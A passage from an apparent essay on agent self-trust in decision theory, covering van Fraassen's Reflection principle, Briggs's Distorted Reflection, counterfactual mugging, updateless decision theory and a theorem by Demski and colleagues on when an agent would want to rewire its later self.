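The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had proposed a similar principle in 1984, for quite different reasons. His Reflection principle tells an agent to treat its later self as an expert:

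P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

Under the reflection principle, P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r, where P₀ is the agent's probability now and P₁ is its probability at some later time. The agent's present probability for A should therefore equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. By the self-trust theorem, logical inductors satisfy an approximate version of this principle in the long run. On Monday, the agent couldn't prove that what it proves on Tuesday will be true. That premise is like the reflection principle with r = 1.

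Van Fraassen's original argument was that anyone who violates the principle can be sold a Dutch book by someone who trades with him at two different times. *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen 1995) illustrates this with a boy called Pierino, who now values a block as much as three marbles and knows that in a year he will value a marble as much as three blocks. He gives up three marbles for one block today, and next year he buys the marbles back for nine blocks. Each trade seems fair to him when he makes it, but he ends up with the same marbles and eight fewer blocks.

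By then van Fraassen no longer wanted to base the case on betting, because betting arguments might rely on too simple a model of choice. He gave the example of a weather forecaster who announces one evening that the chance of rain is 50%, although the forecaster's own procedures guarantee that the morning forecast will be below 20%, whatever data comes in overnight. Something is clearly wrong with the evening forecast, even if nobody bets on it. He therefore argued that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to hold. This principle is more general and also applies to vague opinions.

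The argument from betting still has defenders, but critics say it assumes an agent is certain what its own probabilities are. Zollman (2025), in *Reflection introspection and book*, traces the disagreement to whether agents who lack this certainty are known to act reliably on their probabilities anyway.

Reflection is bad advice for someone who expects her judgement to get worse. Rachael Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* collects the standard counterexamples. Knowing that you are about to take a drug that will make you 99% sure you can fly by flapping your arms is no reason to believe that you can. If you are eating spaghetti, and expect to remember later only that you have it one evening in ten, you shouldn't lower your current probability that you are having spaghetti tonight to 0.1.

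Briggs's repair is to restrict the principle to agents who are certain of two things, that they will update by conditioning and that the evidence they condition on will be true. Given a few idealizing assumptions, the restricted principle follows from the laws of probability. Few real agents are certain of either thing, so Briggs also gives a version for the rest:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D

Here D is the amount by which the agent expects r to exceed the probability that its evidence would justify. In one example, a magician says that a coin has landed heads. You think there is a 90% chance that he knows the result and a 10% chance that he is guessing, but he is so persuasive that you will end up certain of heads. The evidence justifies a probability of only 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, so D is 0.05. If you now suppose that you will be certain of heads, you should be 95% sure that the coin landed heads.

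This correction can reverse the decision about the button. Suppose that on Monday the agent expects that if it reaches a probability of 0.95 on Tuesday, that probability will be 0.1 too high. Its Monday probability, conditional on reaching 0.95 on Tuesday, is then 0.85. Pressing would be worth 8.5 − 15 = −6.5, so the agent should lock the button unless it can make its later self more cautious.

The exception is easy to apply too widely. In another of Briggs's cases, a scientist at a small university has strong evidence for a major discovery, but knows that most scientists in her position come to have justified doubts within three months. Briggs holds that she should be doubtful before the contrary evidence arrives, if she expects that evidence to be accurate and expects to respond to it properly. This seems right, since a good reason to expect such evidence is itself evidence against the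 discovery.

Briggs also explains why the Dutch book doesn't show that everyone must obey Reflection. Someone who violates it because she expects to take the drug has consistent beliefs, including the belief that she will later update badly. Briggs calls this self-doubt rather than incoherence. She loses money on the bets because of a lapse that she correctly foresees, and she would be no better informed if she stopped expecting it.

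### When an agent has no wish to change its later self

An agent may trust its later beliefs and still disapprove of its later choices. Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of choices, so that one decision maker trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to make any of a given list of modifications to the other. An agent's properties tile if its earlier selves trust its later ones in this sense, which leaves the agent no motive to remove those properties.

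Agents that choose by their updated beliefs often fail this test. In the counterfactual mugging problem, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, he asks the agent for $10. After tails, he gives the agent $100, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the agent has seen heads, paying only loses it $10, so it refuses under both causal and evidential decision theory. An agent that follows either theory would therefore want to modify itself before the toss to pay after heads.

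Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this. It uses the agent's original prior to rate each action as part of a policy that covers everything the agent might have observed. The agent then pays after heads without being rewired. Dai described two versions, and the results about trust differ between them.

In the later version, the agent chooses its whole policy in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that it never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, provided the environment is fair, meaning that it rewards policies only for their outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without it, so in a fair environment the two are worth the same. They don't find this result very satisfying, because the single calculation settles everything and the agent never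 has to trust a decision it hasn't yet made. This approach also violates the Vingean principle.

In Dai's earlier version, the agent chooses one action at a time, for the situation it is in, while uncertain what it would choose in others. This is closer to Monday's problem, but the agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice. Someone erases its memory of the first choice before the second, but it always knows which of the two choices it is making. It gets $10 if it picks green both times, $5 if it picks red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be green with probability q, green is worth 10q and red is worth 5(1 − q), so it picks red whenever q is below 1/3. It can therefore end up with $5 when it could have had $10, which gives it a good reason to rewire itself.

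One could simply assume that such problems don't arise, and Demski and colleagues prove a theorem on that basis. They then reject the assumption as "bold and unjustifiable", since the agent ends up trusting itself only because it believes that its decisions are good. Their main theorem replaces it with five more specific conditions:

- Each act of rewiring changes what the agent does in exactly one other situation, and can't force further rewiring.
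- Rewiring the later self to take some action is worth the same as pretending to rewire it when it would take that action anyway.
- The agent knows the rule by which it makes decisions, though not what the rule will select.
- The agent is certain that the later action that looks best on its own is also the one that belongs to the best combination of present and later actions.
- The agent expects a later self that picks its part of the best combination to do at least as well as if it could name the actions in that combination now.

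Suppose that on Monday the agent considers soldering its circuits so that it will take a particular action on Tuesday. By the fairness condition, this is worth no more than making the same motions with a soldering iron when Tuesday's action is already fixed. That is worth no more than the best combination of a Monday action and a Tuesday action. By the last condition, the agent expects to do at least as well if its later self chooses the Tuesday action in that combination unaided. The coordination condition implies that the later self will choose it by following its usual rule, and the agent knows that its later self will follow this rule. So soldering can't be strictly better than the best action that leaves the agent's circuits alone.

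This result is consistent with the Vingean principle, at least in form, because the agent approves of a decision without knowing what it will be. An agent that met these conditions would also start the project that pays 10 if finished and −4 if abandoned, because it would know that its later self would choose the better action and finish.

The result depends mostly on the last condition. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and say that the condition almost violates the principle it was meant to satisfy. Suppose the agent currently estimates that the best action it could force on Tuesday is worth 8. If it expects only 7 from whatever its later self decides, perhaps because it isn't sure where the calculation will lead, it will give up as much as 1 in value to have the soldering done. The condition rules out such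 doubts, even though they are what makes trust difficult. The limit on rewiring is also severe, but Demski and colleagues expect that future work can relax it considerably.

The proof also assumes that the agent can reason accurately about its own expected values, the sort of self-reference the 2013 scheme was designed to handle. Demski and colleagues would rather build on logical induction, because it allows limited computing time. But an updateless agent keeps returning to its prior, and a logical inductor's prior is poor, so an agent built on one needs some way to benefit from what it works out later.

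Demski and colleagues illustrate their aim with another version of counterfactual mugging, in which the predictor uses a biased coin and first lets the agent watch some practice tosses. If he predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should pay only if its estimated chance of heads is below 10/11. If he averages over all the tosses it might have seen, the agent should ignore the tosses and pay, as it would with a fair coin. So even an updateless agent can act on new information when it has no good reason to ignore it. Demski and colleagues would like the same to hold for the results of long calculations. They conjecture that a modified form of logical induction would permit this and lead to a more realistic theorem about trust, but they have not proved it.

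Even with such a theorem, the agent would be judging its later decisions by its own prior. For example, the agent that is almost certain that lifting its left arm leads to hell expects its later self to keep the arm down, and doesn't want to change this. It can trust itself completely for the rest of its life without its regret getting any smaller.
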